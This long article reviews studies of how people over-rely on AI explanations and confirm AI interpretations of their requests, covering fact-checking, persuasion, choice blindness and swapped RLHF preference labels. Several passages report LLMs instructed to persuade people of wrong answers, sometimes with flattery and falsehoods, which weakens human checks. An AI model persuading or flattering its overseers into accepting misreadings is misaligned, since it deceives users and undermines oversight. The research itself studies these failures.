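It's less certain how much of the harm came from the reasoning and how much from the verdict. A wrong verdict alone lowered accuracy somewhat, but not by a statistically significant amount. Adding quotations and reasoning made the drop more than twice as large on the log-odds scale, which suggests the argument made a wrong verdict more convincing. But the reported tests compare each group with the unassisted one, so they don't directly test what the reasoning added. A wrong verdict also did significant harm when it came with only a confidence score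 and no reasoning, while reasoning without a verdict did no significant harm.

The workers knew the AI could be wrong, because the tutorial told them to be critical of it and a warning appeared above its output each time. In a follow-up, the researchers doubled people's hourly pay if they got at least 80 percent of their ratings right. Unassisted workers' accuracy on the sentences the AI had misjudged rose from 61.4 to 67.1 percent, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it. People also spent more time per sentence with every kind of help than without it, so they weren't just accepting the AI's answer to finish sooner.

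Showing people opposing arguments removed both the harm and the benefit. People may have ignored both arguments, since they had twice as much text to read as in the next longest condition. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides.

### What changed as people got better

A third wave of experiments used the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Unassisted accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen to 74.1 percent. The quotations no longer helped, and the AI's full output, including its confidence score, now reduced accuracy to 70.0 percent. The full output without the confidence score made no significant difference.

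People who have become better at a task have more to lose by following an AI that is right only 60.5 percent of the time. Practice may not be the only cause, though, because the better workers may also have been more likely to come back. In either case, a company that tested an AI explanation on new staff couldn't assume it would still be harmless a year later.

### When showing the argument would be worth it

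Jain and colleagues cite *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) as one of the earlier studies that documented a trade-off between relying on AI too much and relying on it too little. The fact-checking results show the same problem, since the AI's full argument was among the most helpful kinds of assistance when the AI was right and among the most harmful when it was wrong.

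Which kind of help is better therefore depends on how often the model is right. Call that share p. If the accuracy rates from the experiment stayed the same, people's overall accuracy would be:

with quotations, reasoning and verdict: 86p + 45(1 − p)

with quotations only: 79.3p + 64(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is about .74. If the model is right more often than that, the full argument gives more accurate answers on average. This threshold is rough, because the rates come from difficult sentences and would probably be different on easy ones. But Jain and colleagues found that some other kinds of help beat the quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident.

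Seth Herd guessed that the language models of 2024 understood what people meant more than 90 percent of the time. If he was right and these rates applied to intent checks, adding reasons would make people's answers more accurate overall. But people would catch only 45 percent of the model's misreadings instead of 64 percent, and catching misreadings is the purpose of the check. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would choose the version in which people miss more misreadings.

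### More persuasive reasons

The DeepMind groups saw very different amounts of text, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reasons. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, showed all 320 participants a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o and varied only the explanation that came with it. Participants read a short table of facts about a person and predicted either whether that person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. A quarter of them saw no explanation, and the rest saw one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

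Only the neutral explanation made people follow the AI significantly more often. The effect was weaker with the moderately persuasive explanation and weakest with the extreme one, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. Average accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and become less accurate.

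It may seem odd that people could follow a fairly accurate model more often without becoming more accurate. GPT-4o was right about 70 percent of the time, so the change in people's accuracy is roughly:

0.7 × (increase in following right predictions) − 0.3 × (increase in following wrong predictions)

If people followed both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which would be easy to miss with 80 people in each group. In an exploratory analysis, the rate at which people followed wrong predictions rose at least as much as the rate for right ones. This finding needs to be replicated, but it fits the DeepMind result that an explanation can make people agree with a model more often without helping them tell when it's right.

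The experiment had no unassisted group, so we can't tell how much the prediction itself influenced people. But it suggests that a plain reason can be enough to increase agreement. A reason as plain as "You mentioned a budget" might affect the manager more than a sales pitch would.

### Talking people out of an answer they had already given

The participants in those two studies didn't have to record their own answer before seeing the AI's. The manager had something in mind when she wrote her message, so experiments in which people answer first are closer to her situation.

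In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would finish their studies or drop out, saw an AI's suggestion, and then chose again. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent of the time if it was wrong. They could somewhat tell good advice from bad, but still gave up a third of the correct answers that the AI challenged.

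Some participants also saw which facts about the student had most influenced the AI's suggestion, highlighted in the table, drawn as a bar chart or written out as text. The odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. These estimates are very uncertain, and the true figure for the text could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. The 6.5 figure applies to people with no previous experience of AI. For people with experience, the same analysis implies that the text multiplied the odds by only about 1.8.

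Inexperienced people who read the text explanation switched 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73 percent of the time when it was wrong. The explanation persuaded them but did little to help them judge the advice. However, the data on text and bar charts came from a second round that used a different AI from the first, so some of the apparent effect of the explanations may have come from that change.

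Many participants barely read the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one of them to choose the incorrect option, and 87 percent of those who saw it didn't comply. This was the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. But participants also spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in about 45 percent of cases overall. An explanation may persuade people partly by being there, because it suggests that the model has reasons for its answer.

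A conversation is a more forceful kind of argument. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students 30 two-choice questions, mostly on science and probability. The students then received advice on five of the questions and answered those again. In the third of four experiments, with 420 participants, the final piece of advice was always wrong. It was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average.

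Some students saw only a line saying that the other answer was correct. Others chatted for up to five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to persuade them and allowed to say false things. The line changed 17 percent of the students' answers and the conversation changed 42 percent. The researchers estimated that about 3 percent would have switched by chance.

An answer without reasons persuaded about one student in six to abandon something they were almost sure of, and the conversation more than doubled that share. But in a conversation, the model can also respond to objections and flatter people, as well as give reasons. Across all four experiments, students and other participants were more likely to give in when the model's opening message flattered them. This is only a correlation, but it's another reason not to attribute the whole difference to the quality of the arguments.

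### Could people tell a good argument from a bad one?

We often treat a good argument as evidence that the person making it is right. This makes some sense with people, who tend to struggle to defend a false claim about something they don't understand well. It may work less well with language models, which can write a fluent defence of almost anything.

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human participants as advisors, both instructed to argue for an assigned answer. People ended up choosing the advised answer in 83 percent of conversations with GPT-5 and 65 percent of those with a human advisor. These figures include cases where they had already agreed with the advisor.

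In the final conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time. Human advisors persuaded participants 65 percent of the time when they argued for the correct answer and 33 percent when they argued for the wrong one. GPT-5 succeeded 78 percent of the time with the correct answer and 63 percent with the wrong one. The gap looks smaller for GPT-5, but the difference between the two gaps wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment leaves open whether a good argument from a model is weaker evidence than a good argument from a person.

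Reasons can help people who already know something about the question, because they can look for flaws in an argument but not in a bare answer. In the third experiment, students who saw the reasons and got no feedback on their answers accepted GPT-4.5's position in 81 percent of their early disagreements when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. Students who saw only the single line accepted it 25 percent of the time when it was right and 32 percent when it was wrong.

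This advantage depended on how confident people were. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments and estimated that, among people who had been 50 percent confident, the model's success rate was only about 1 percentage point higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Among people who had been 90 percent confident, the difference was about 17 points, but the estimates still imply that the model would persuade about 60 percent of those who had been right.

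Students were also less likely to accept wrong advice if they found out that the model had been wrong before. In the third experiment, some students talked to an assistant that gave them wrong advice four times in a row. Of those who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 21 percent accepted its wrong advice on the final question, compared with 48 percent of those who didn't. Without feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right.

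### Keeping the evidence within reach

People may rely less on an explanation if they can easily check the evidence behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 people, who each considered eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. An AI gave a verdict on each claim and its level of certainty. Depending on the condition, it explained the verdict, explained why it was uncertain, or gave no explanation. Everyone could click to open the two documents the verdict was based on.

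People overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whichever explanation they saw and whether or not the AI was right. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but relied on them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This is somewhat reassuring, because if people turn to the evidence when something seems wrong, the kind of explanation they see may matter less than the studies of persuasion suggest.

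That depends on the evidence being easy to reach. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people opened links to sources only 22 to 28 percent of the time. It may also depend on the question people are trying to answer. In early trials of their own study, the researchers asked whether each claim was true, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. To draw attention to the AI, the researchers instead asked people whether they would use its prediction or do more research.

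An intent check resembles the changed version because it asks a person to evaluate the model's output. "Do you want me to keep the 500 highest spenders?" directs the manager's attention to the model's idea, whereas "Which customers should get the mailing?" would direct it to her own.

### Reasons for an interpretation

None of these experiments asked people to judge what they themselves had meant, so applying their results to a model's stated interpretation takes some inference. The biggest difference is that the manager can't look up what she meant, whereas a fact-checker who doubts an AI's argument about algae can open the page it quotes or look for a better source.

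A rater can check part of the model's justification against the conversation. If the justification is "you mentioned a budget, so you probably want the top spenders", she can scroll up and see whether she mentioned a budget. But she can check whether she wanted the top spenders only against her memory of what she had in mind, and finding that she did mention a budget may make her more inclined to trust the rest.

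If she clearly remembers wanting to remove people who had unsubscribed, the justification may even help her, because she can see that the budget wasn't her reason. If her memory is vague, she is more like the students who were unsure of their answers, who were about as easy to persuade of a wrong answer as of a right one.

The model could have given an equally good reason for a different interpretation, such as "You're planning a spring mailing, so you probably want people who bought something last spring." The manager is planning a spring mailing, just as she did mention a budget. A true detail and a sensible-sounding inference can support several incompatible interpretations, so the model's ability to justify one of them is weak evidence that she meant it.

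The fact-checking results suggest giving her information without a conclusion. For example, the model could tell her that the list has 4,200 names, that 310 have unsubscribed and that 1,500 haven't bought anything for two years. The number of unsubscribed people might remind her why she wrote the message. But the model would still choose which facts to show. If it reported only how much each customer had spent, it could steer her toward a spending cutoff without ever suggesting one.

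She would also get little of the feedback that made the students in Jones and colleagues' study more cautious. Nobody marks her answer after she confirms an interpretation. She might find out weeks later that it was wrong, when someone who had unsubscribed complains about getting the mailing, or she might never find out.

An outside rater can also confirm that the manager mentioned a budget, but he can't check the rest against a memory of what she intended.

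## When the rater is the person who made the request

If the shop manager had something definite in mind when she wrote her message, she should be harder to mislead than an outside rater. That would be a good reason to have the person who made the request do the check. But participants in the experiments on suggested labels and supporting arguments didn't answer questions about their own wishes, so the results don't show how much knowing what she meant would protect her.

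### Why an author might do better, or worse

Suppose three customers complained last month that they were still getting mailings after unsubscribing. The manager wrote her message because of those complaints, and nobody else who reads it knows about them. If she thinks of them when the model's sentence appears, she will see straight away that it misstates what she wanted.

The manager also has a stake in the result. She could lose business if the mailing goes to the wrong customers, while a crowdworker gets the same pay either way. Offering a bonus did little to improve accuracy in Beck and colleagues' emissions study, so a stake may not help much with mistakes that are hard to see, but it should at least make her read the sentence.

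However, people often write a request before they have worked out what they want. If the manager only felt that the list had become unmanageable, "keep the 500 highest spenders" doesn't contradict anything she had in mind. Even a definite intention can fade if she serves several customers during the twenty minutes the assistant works before showing its plan. In experiments on choice blindness, people often fail to notice when the experimenter swaps a choice they made moments earlier for a different one.

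The conversation itself may also lower her guard, if the assistant's questions leave her feeling understood.

### Two questions before the answer

Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people and six everyday decision scenarios, such as choosing a smart lock, renting a flat in Chicago or planning a night in New York. Each person worked through three scenarios with a chat assistant. Every scenario had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves or have someone do it.

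The assistant answered half the participants immediately. It asked the other half about two of the three open preferences first, then gave an answer that followed their choices. The researchers had prepared the paragraphs in advance, one for each part of the decision. One of each person's three answers met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might read a recommendation to do so using a mounting bracket that takes two weeks to arrive.

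Participants could catch such a fault without outside knowledge because the list of requirements stayed on screen beside the chat. They either marked the paragraphs they wanted changed or accepted the whole answer.

| | No questions | After two questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
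| Faulty paragraph left alone | 57% | 66% | No |
| Fault named in a written request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Fault noticed, as people recalled afterwards | 50% | 40% | No |
| Answers for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
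| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |

Acceptance rose by 13 percentage points for faulty answers and 15 for correct ones, so people became more willing to accept answers in general without obviously getting worse at telling faulty answers from correct ones. Some of this change is a benefit, because the assistant had followed their preferences and they had less to object to. They made requests based on personal taste for 11 percent of answers, down from 19 percent.

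The more direct measures of whether people missed the fault were not significant. Acceptance is less direct because someone who overlooked the late bracket but asked for a cheaper lock would count as not having accepted the answer. All the direct measures moved toward less scrutiny, but with 90 people in each group, differences of this size could be chance. The experiment shows that people accepted more faulty answers after questions, but it doesn't firmly show that they failed to spot more faults.

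The location of the fault made a clearer difference. People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 60 percent of its faulty answers when the fault was in a part it had asked about, compared with 43 percent when the fault was in the part it hadn't. They also named the fault less often when it was in a part the assistant had asked about, in 23 percent of cases compared with 37 percent. People who got no questions accepted 39 percent, which is close to the 43 percent, so most of the extra acceptance came from faults in parts the assistant had asked about.

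Something similar could happen to the manager. Suppose the assistant asks whether the mailing should go by post or email, and she chooses post. It then proposes to "post the catalogue to the 500 highest spenders." The proposal includes her own choice, which may make the rest of it look right too.

### What it means to feel understood

Zheng and colleagues draw on Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's 1991 account of conversational grounding to explain these results. Grounding is how speakers establish that they have understood each other well enough to carry on. If a friend suggests meeting at the café and you ask "The one by the station?", a "yes" is enough for both of you to move on to choosing a time.

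Your friend's "yes" settles which café they meant, but it doesn't guarantee that the café will be open. Similarly, a participant who said "I'll fit it myself" and then read a recommendation to do so had good evidence that the assistant had understood their preference, but no evidence that it had respected the deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treated the whole installation question as settled and saw less reason to recheck it.

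People's ratings of their general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that participants came to see the particular task as settled without changing their opinion of the assistant. But when asked directly, 81 percent agreed at least slightly that the questions had made them trust the final answer more, so the general trust scale may have missed a change.

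A simpler explanation is that people accepted the personalised paragraphs because they liked the recommendations. Those paragraphs followed the participant's own choices on the parts the assistant had asked about, while the remaining paragraph followed an option picked at random. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate this explanation from grounding, and suspect that both played a role. They also point out that people who have already thought about a topic may read about it faster.

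An experiment could separate the first two explanations by collecting everyone's preferences on a form a day earlier. The assistant could then give equally personalised answers to people it had questioned and people it hadn't. If the questions still raised acceptance, personalisation couldn't be the whole cause.

### How close this comes to an intent check

The requests in this experiment came only partly from the participants. Their preferences were their own, but the researchers had written the requirements and the request itself, which participants sent by pressing a button. All the planted faults broke those assigned requirements. After the experiment, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. In 24 percent of the cases where participants said they had, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged. Some may have overstated what they had noticed,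 and others may not have cared about a deadline that someone else had made up.

A real author might care more, since she would have to live without a lock for the extra week. But she also wouldn't have a list of her requirements beside the chat. It's hard to say which difference would matter more.

The assistant also asked participants about open preferences and never told them how it interpreted their request. If being questioned makes people feel understood, a correct-sounding summary of their request might do so more strongly, but the experiment didn't test that.

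Finally, the questions improved the answers, so accepting more answers was partly sensible. A stated interpretation doesn't improve the answer by itself. If it's wrong and the author accepts it, she gains only the feeling that the matter is settled.

Questions can also change the request. In *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026), people set up household reminders by describing them in everyday language, and the assistant asked whether it should remind them "just this once, or every time?" People often fit their requests to one of the two options even when their needs were more nuanced. Someone who wanted a reminder only on days when they had cooked might settle for one every day. The researchers saw a benefit in this, because the simpler requests were easier for the system to carry out correctly. But a record of these requests would make people's wishes look simpler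 than they were.

### When people want to be asked

Users seem to want more opportunities to step in, so having assistants ask fewer questions may not suit them, even if questions make people less careful. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as booking a trip or editing an image. In their first study, seven of eight participants disliked having to wait until the end to check the work. One complained that the results were "so far off from what I originally intended" and that an earlier pause would have let them explain.

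The researchers then worked out when an agent should pause. Their method assumes that a person who finds a mistake goes back to the last step they approved, looks through the steps after it, corrects the first faulty one and waits for the agent to redo the rest. Frequent checks take time, but finding a mistake late also adds time. The expected time to finish the task is therefore the time for the next check plus the probability-weighted average of two times: the remaining time if everything so far is right, and the time to search, correct, redo and finish if it isn't.

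In one of their examples, an agent takes five steps with success rates of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent. It gets all five right only about 32 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.85), so a single check at the end will usually find a mistake. If each check, inspection and repeated step takes one unit of time, a person who has approved the first step should next check after the second, third and fifth.

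In a larger study, 48 people supervised simulated agents with this kind of schedule and with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks reduced average completion time by 13.54 percent, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

That is good evidence for checking partway through a long task, but weaker evidence about misunderstood requests, because the method assumes that people always judge correctly when they check. If someone approves a faulty step, the schedule treats everything up to that point as correct, and a later search for the mistake starts in the wrong place. The method also treats the starting point as correct and never schedules a check before the first action, which is when the manager would see "keep the 500 highest spenders".

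People missed mistakes in 5 of the 40 trials in the first study. In two of those, the agent had booked a hotel that was slightly more expensive but better connected to public transport. Zhou and colleagues call this choice arguably worse but not objectively wrong. A vague request leaves room for many such choices, and a person who sees a sensible reason for one may accept it even if they would have chosen differently.

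### Judging a restatement

Programmers can confirm what they mean without reading a whole program by checking a test, which gives an input and the output the program should produce. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, had a model write tests and asked 15 programmers whether each one matched what the program was supposed to do. The system then discarded candidate programs that contradicted their answers, and the programmers looked for a correct one among the rest.

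Programmers who judged tests first got the final answer right 84 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for those who went straight to the programs. *Intent Formalization* (2026), a later article that argues for this approach, gives an example of why it works. A developer asks for the elements that two lists share and, by rejecting one proposed output, shows that repeated elements should appear only once, which they might not have thought to write down.

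In a third version, the programmers saw only the input and had to supply the output. This gives a direct comparison between judging an answer and producing one. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, so the right answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw the model's answer of 0 accepted it. When the answer was hidden, half said 0 and half said 3, presumably because those who said 3 looked for a gap inside the list and forgot about 0.

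So the model's answer probably changed what some of these people would have said, in this case for the better, although only about five people saw each version. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have caught the mistake if the model had proposed 3. They didn't test that, but on another task the model's tests were wrong, and everyone who judged them noticed. One of those tests treated "Hello_world" as entirely lowercase, despite the capital H. A proposed answer of 3 would be more dangerous, because people make that mistake on their own.

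A system for engineers comes closest to an intent check. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) uses a language model to turn a plain-language requirement into a formula in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a machine should behave over time. The system translates the formula back into plain language, and the user accepts that restatement or explains what's wrong with it. In one example, a user wants a projector blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. In the restatement, the blind is closed "at some point" within 300 seconds, so the user corrects it.

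This restatement has an advantage over asking a model how it interprets a request. Madaan and colleagues warned that GPT-3 might state one interpretation and base its output on another. Ye and Yin's system describes the formula itself, so if the translation back is accurate, the user reads what the system will do.

The system was tested in 280 sessions, with 40 requirements for each of seven language models. Participants accepted a restatement within ten rounds in 202 of them. They clearly weren't accepting everything, since they accepted a restatement in only 3 of 40 sessions with the weakest model, which had produced a correct formula for 6.8 percent of a larger set of requirements. With one of the strong models, they accepted a restatement in all 40 sessions.

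That is reassuring about bad mistakes, but the weakest model's formulas were probably so far off that anyone would have rejected them. A strong model's rare mistakes may be harder to notice. We also can't tell from the acceptance rates how many of the 202 accepted formulas did what the person had originally wanted. Ye and Yin had experts review 634 accepted formulas, and the experts found 629 correct. But that review tested the system's automated judge, a language model that stood in for the user in the larger experiments, so we can't tell from it how often a person would catch the same mistakes in a restatement of their own request.

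Ye and Yin also ask users to compare the restatement with their current intent, so a change of mind counts as a success, as it does under Glassman's standard.

### Database queries that look right

Databases are a harder case because a wrong query can return a believable number. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 12 questions to 20 people who knew SQL, the usual language for database queries. Half the participants wrote the queries by hand, and the other half asked in plain language and checked the SQL that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote.

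The people using GPT-4o were about 31 percent faster per question but got 46 percent of the questions right, compared with 64 percent for those who worked by hand. The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), and part of it came from one session in which the system kept timing out. In both groups, more than half the wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. When asked how many authors were named Adam, for example, four of the ten people using GPT-4o submitted a query that also counted authors with the surname Adams and returned 39 instead of 21.

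People's satisfaction did little to help spot these mistakes. The researchers recorded some participants thinking aloud and compared their remarks with their results. In the GPT-4o group, people got 57 percent of questions right when they had said something positive and 38 percent when they hadn't. With four people, that difference could easily be chance. Among those who wrote their own queries, the figures were 65 and 67 percent.

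Ipeirotis and Zheng say the main question their study leaves open is whether users catch a query that is "quietly wrong." They propose planting such queries and counting how many people notice. Their participants could read SQL, so they had a better chance of catching a mistake than most users do.

Explaining the query in words might help. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an earlier study of 30 people who used SQLucid, a system that explains its queries in plain language, highlights the matching parts and lets users edit them. Participants completed 85 percent of their tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 56 and 67 percent with two other systems. But the highlighting and editing may account for some of the difference.

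Even after someone confirms the right interpretation, the system can lose part of the request. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) compares two ways of using a confirmed interpretation. One keeps the original request and adds a sentence with the user's choice, and the other rewrites the whole request around that choice. The share of correct results was 8.5 percentage points lower with rewriting, which usually kept the choice but lost some other requirement. A requester who has just made that choice may be especially likely to miss such a loss, much as Zheng and colleagues' participants missed the late bracket after choosing to install the lock themselves.

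### The missing comparison

None of these studies recorded what authors wanted before they saw the model's interpretation and then compared that record with what they accepted, and a search found no experiments that did. The programmers and database users worked on assigned questions, which gave the researchers a correct answer to check against but meant that participants didn't have to remember what they themselves had wanted.

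The missing comparison also depends on people having wanted something specific enough to record. *Never the Number* (2026) describes a system that shows users, in plain language, the exact question it will answer with a number, on the grounds that users "can check a sentence" even if they can't check a database query. In one example, a user asks for total sales at a city's premium and standard stores, and some stores belong to both groups, so adding the two totals would count those stores twice. The user can read a sentence that proposes counting each store once, and may well agree to it. But if they didn't know the groups overlapped, they had no earlier intention about those stores for the sentence to match.

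## Whether there was a settled intent to begin with

Like the user who didn't know that some stores belonged to both groups, the shop manager may not have had an intention about this when she wrote her request. If she accepts "keep the 500 highest spenders", the model hasn't misread her unless she originally meant something else. She could have come to say "yes" in three ways.

She may have had a definite intent that the model's sentence displaced. In that case, she meant "remove people who unsubscribed", but when she came back and read the model's sensible sentence about spending, she didn't think of the customers' complaints.

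Or she may have felt that the list had become too long without having thought about who should go, and then taken the answer from the sentence.

She may also have had a definite intent but, on reflection, prefer the model's idea. She still remembers the complaints, but she sees what the mailing will cost and decides a short list of good customers is the better plan this spring.

A log of confirmations records the same "yes" in all three cases. If the model's stated interpretation displaced the rater's intent, the check failed. If it filled a gap in her intent, the check may have helped her decide, but it didn't catch or confirm anything. If she changed her mind, the check succeeded by Glassman's standard.

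Most requests probably mix these cases. The manager could be definite about the people who unsubscribed and vague about how many names should remain, and she may never have considered whether the assistant should delete the others or just skip them this time. So whether she had an intent is a separate question for each point that the model's reading covers.

### Preferences that people form while answering

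Many psychologists think that people commonly have no settled intent on some points. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed two decades of research suggesting that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. He opens with a joke from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence on preferences favours the third umpire's view.

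Much of that evidence comes from studies of gambling. In one, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered bets to people on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. In a typical pair, the safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Each bet is worth 9 chips on average.

People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88 percent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent asked more for the long shot. Slovic attributes this partly to anchoring. People setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets give the odds more weight. So it's hard to say which bet these people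 "really" preferred.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit this result, with controls for 13 possible flaws, but the reversals remained. Other researchers eventually eliminated them, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which are mostly absent when someone confirms an assistant's reading of their request.

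Slovic also draws on John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who describe an "adaptive decision maker". On their account, people put their preferences together on the spot instead of looking them up on a master list. They use whatever shortcut suits the task, such as adjusting from a starting number, going by the most important feature, or ignoring what the options have in common. The preferences they form depend on time pressure, wording and the kind of answer the question calls for.

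This supports the idea that the manager had no settled view about a spending cutoff, but it gives much less reason to doubt that she meant to remove people who had unsubscribed. Slovic applies the theory to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job or a surgical treatment. Three customers asked the manager to stop writing to them, and she would hardly have had to construct a preference to want to stop.

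The gamblers also reported what they preferred at that moment, whereas in an intent check the manager reports what she meant by a message she has already sent. She may have constructed one preference while writing the message and another while reading the reply, but the second isn't what she meant. The first could still have been a real preference, even if she constructed it as she wrote.

### Swapping people's choices

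People who form a definite preference and act on it might still not notice when somebody hands them the opposite. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested this with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen picture across the table and asked why they had picked it. On 3 of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to give them the face they had rejected instead.

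Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. Even with what they said afterwards included, the total was no more than 26 percent. They did no better when the two faces looked quite different. Unlimited time to choose helped a little.

People also explained choices they hadn't made. Some named features that only the swapped face had. Others gave what must have been their original reason, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real ones. So the manager's giving a good reason for wanting the top spenders doesn't show that she wanted them all along.

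A rater's confidence that she would catch a misreading doesn't help much either. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 percent said they would have noticed such a swap.

Still, 13 percent is a poor estimate of how often authors would catch a misreading of their requests. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them, as an intent check does. The trick also presented the false choice as one the participant had just made, while a model's reading is openly a guess. The researchers accepted that people can form very specific intentions beforehand, but thought this shouldn't be taken for granted in everyday decisions.

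### Opinions people had just given

Choosing between faces is a matter of taste, and little depends on it. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. Glue on the back of the clipboard then pulled a slip of paper off the first page, uncovering reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to agree that it should be permitted.

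In the next step, which resembled an intent check, the participant read the statement aloud and the experimenter summed up their view by asking, "so you do agree that...?" Participants could easily correct the summary without embarrassment, since anyone can misread a statement or mark the wrong end of a scale. They corrected 41 percent of the reversals on the spot. The figure rises to slightly under half if we include those who said afterwards that something had felt wrong. At least once, 69 percent of participants let a reversal pass, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view.

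People corrected a reversed statement more often when they had stronger opinions on it, as we would expect if a definite intent protects against a misreading. But even when people had chosen 1 or 9, they missed 31 percent of the reversals. How strong people said their moral opinions were in general didn't predict whether they would notice.

Hall and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that people who defend the opposite of an opinion they gave a few minutes earlier never really held it, because that would imply that half of Swedes have no articulate views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. By the same reasoning, no intent check could ever fail, because accepting a misreading would prove that the person had no real intent that could be misread.

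In *Self-delivered misinformation*, another experiment with altered questionnaire answers, participants corrected 61 percent of the alterations, but 72 percent of participants missed at least one of three. People in these experiments noticed alterations more often when the answers concerned opinions than faces. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but an author's chance of catching a misreading probably depends on how definite her intent was. Even with a definite intent, she may have a considerable chance of missing it.

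### Swapped choices between AI responses

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to the comparisons that developers use for RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 short conversations with an assistant and picked the better of two responses in each. After half of these choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and required them to explain their choice. Four of these pages showed the response they had rejected.

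Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and didn't comment on the other 91 percent. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants didn't object to any of their four swaps.

Wu sorted the written explanations by which response they fitted:

| What the explanation showed | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
| Fitted the response the person had originally chosen ("Recall") | 69 | 34.5% |
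| Fitted the swapped response ("Accepted") | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to fit either ("Generic") | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case from the "Accepted" group, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response about the brightness of the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

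The three kinds of explanation suggest different things about what people had in mind. Someone who gives a reason that fits the original response has evidently retained something from the first choice, even without objecting to the swap. "Good response. I like it" could come from a person who barely had a preference. Only the 21 percent clearly took their reasons from the swapped response, and even they may not have had a firm preference to give up, since a person without one could also describe the response they were shown.

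Many of the preferences seem to have been weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. The text was new to them, and some pairs may have been very similar, because Wu required only a small difference in wording. The participants were also all outside raters with no personal stake.

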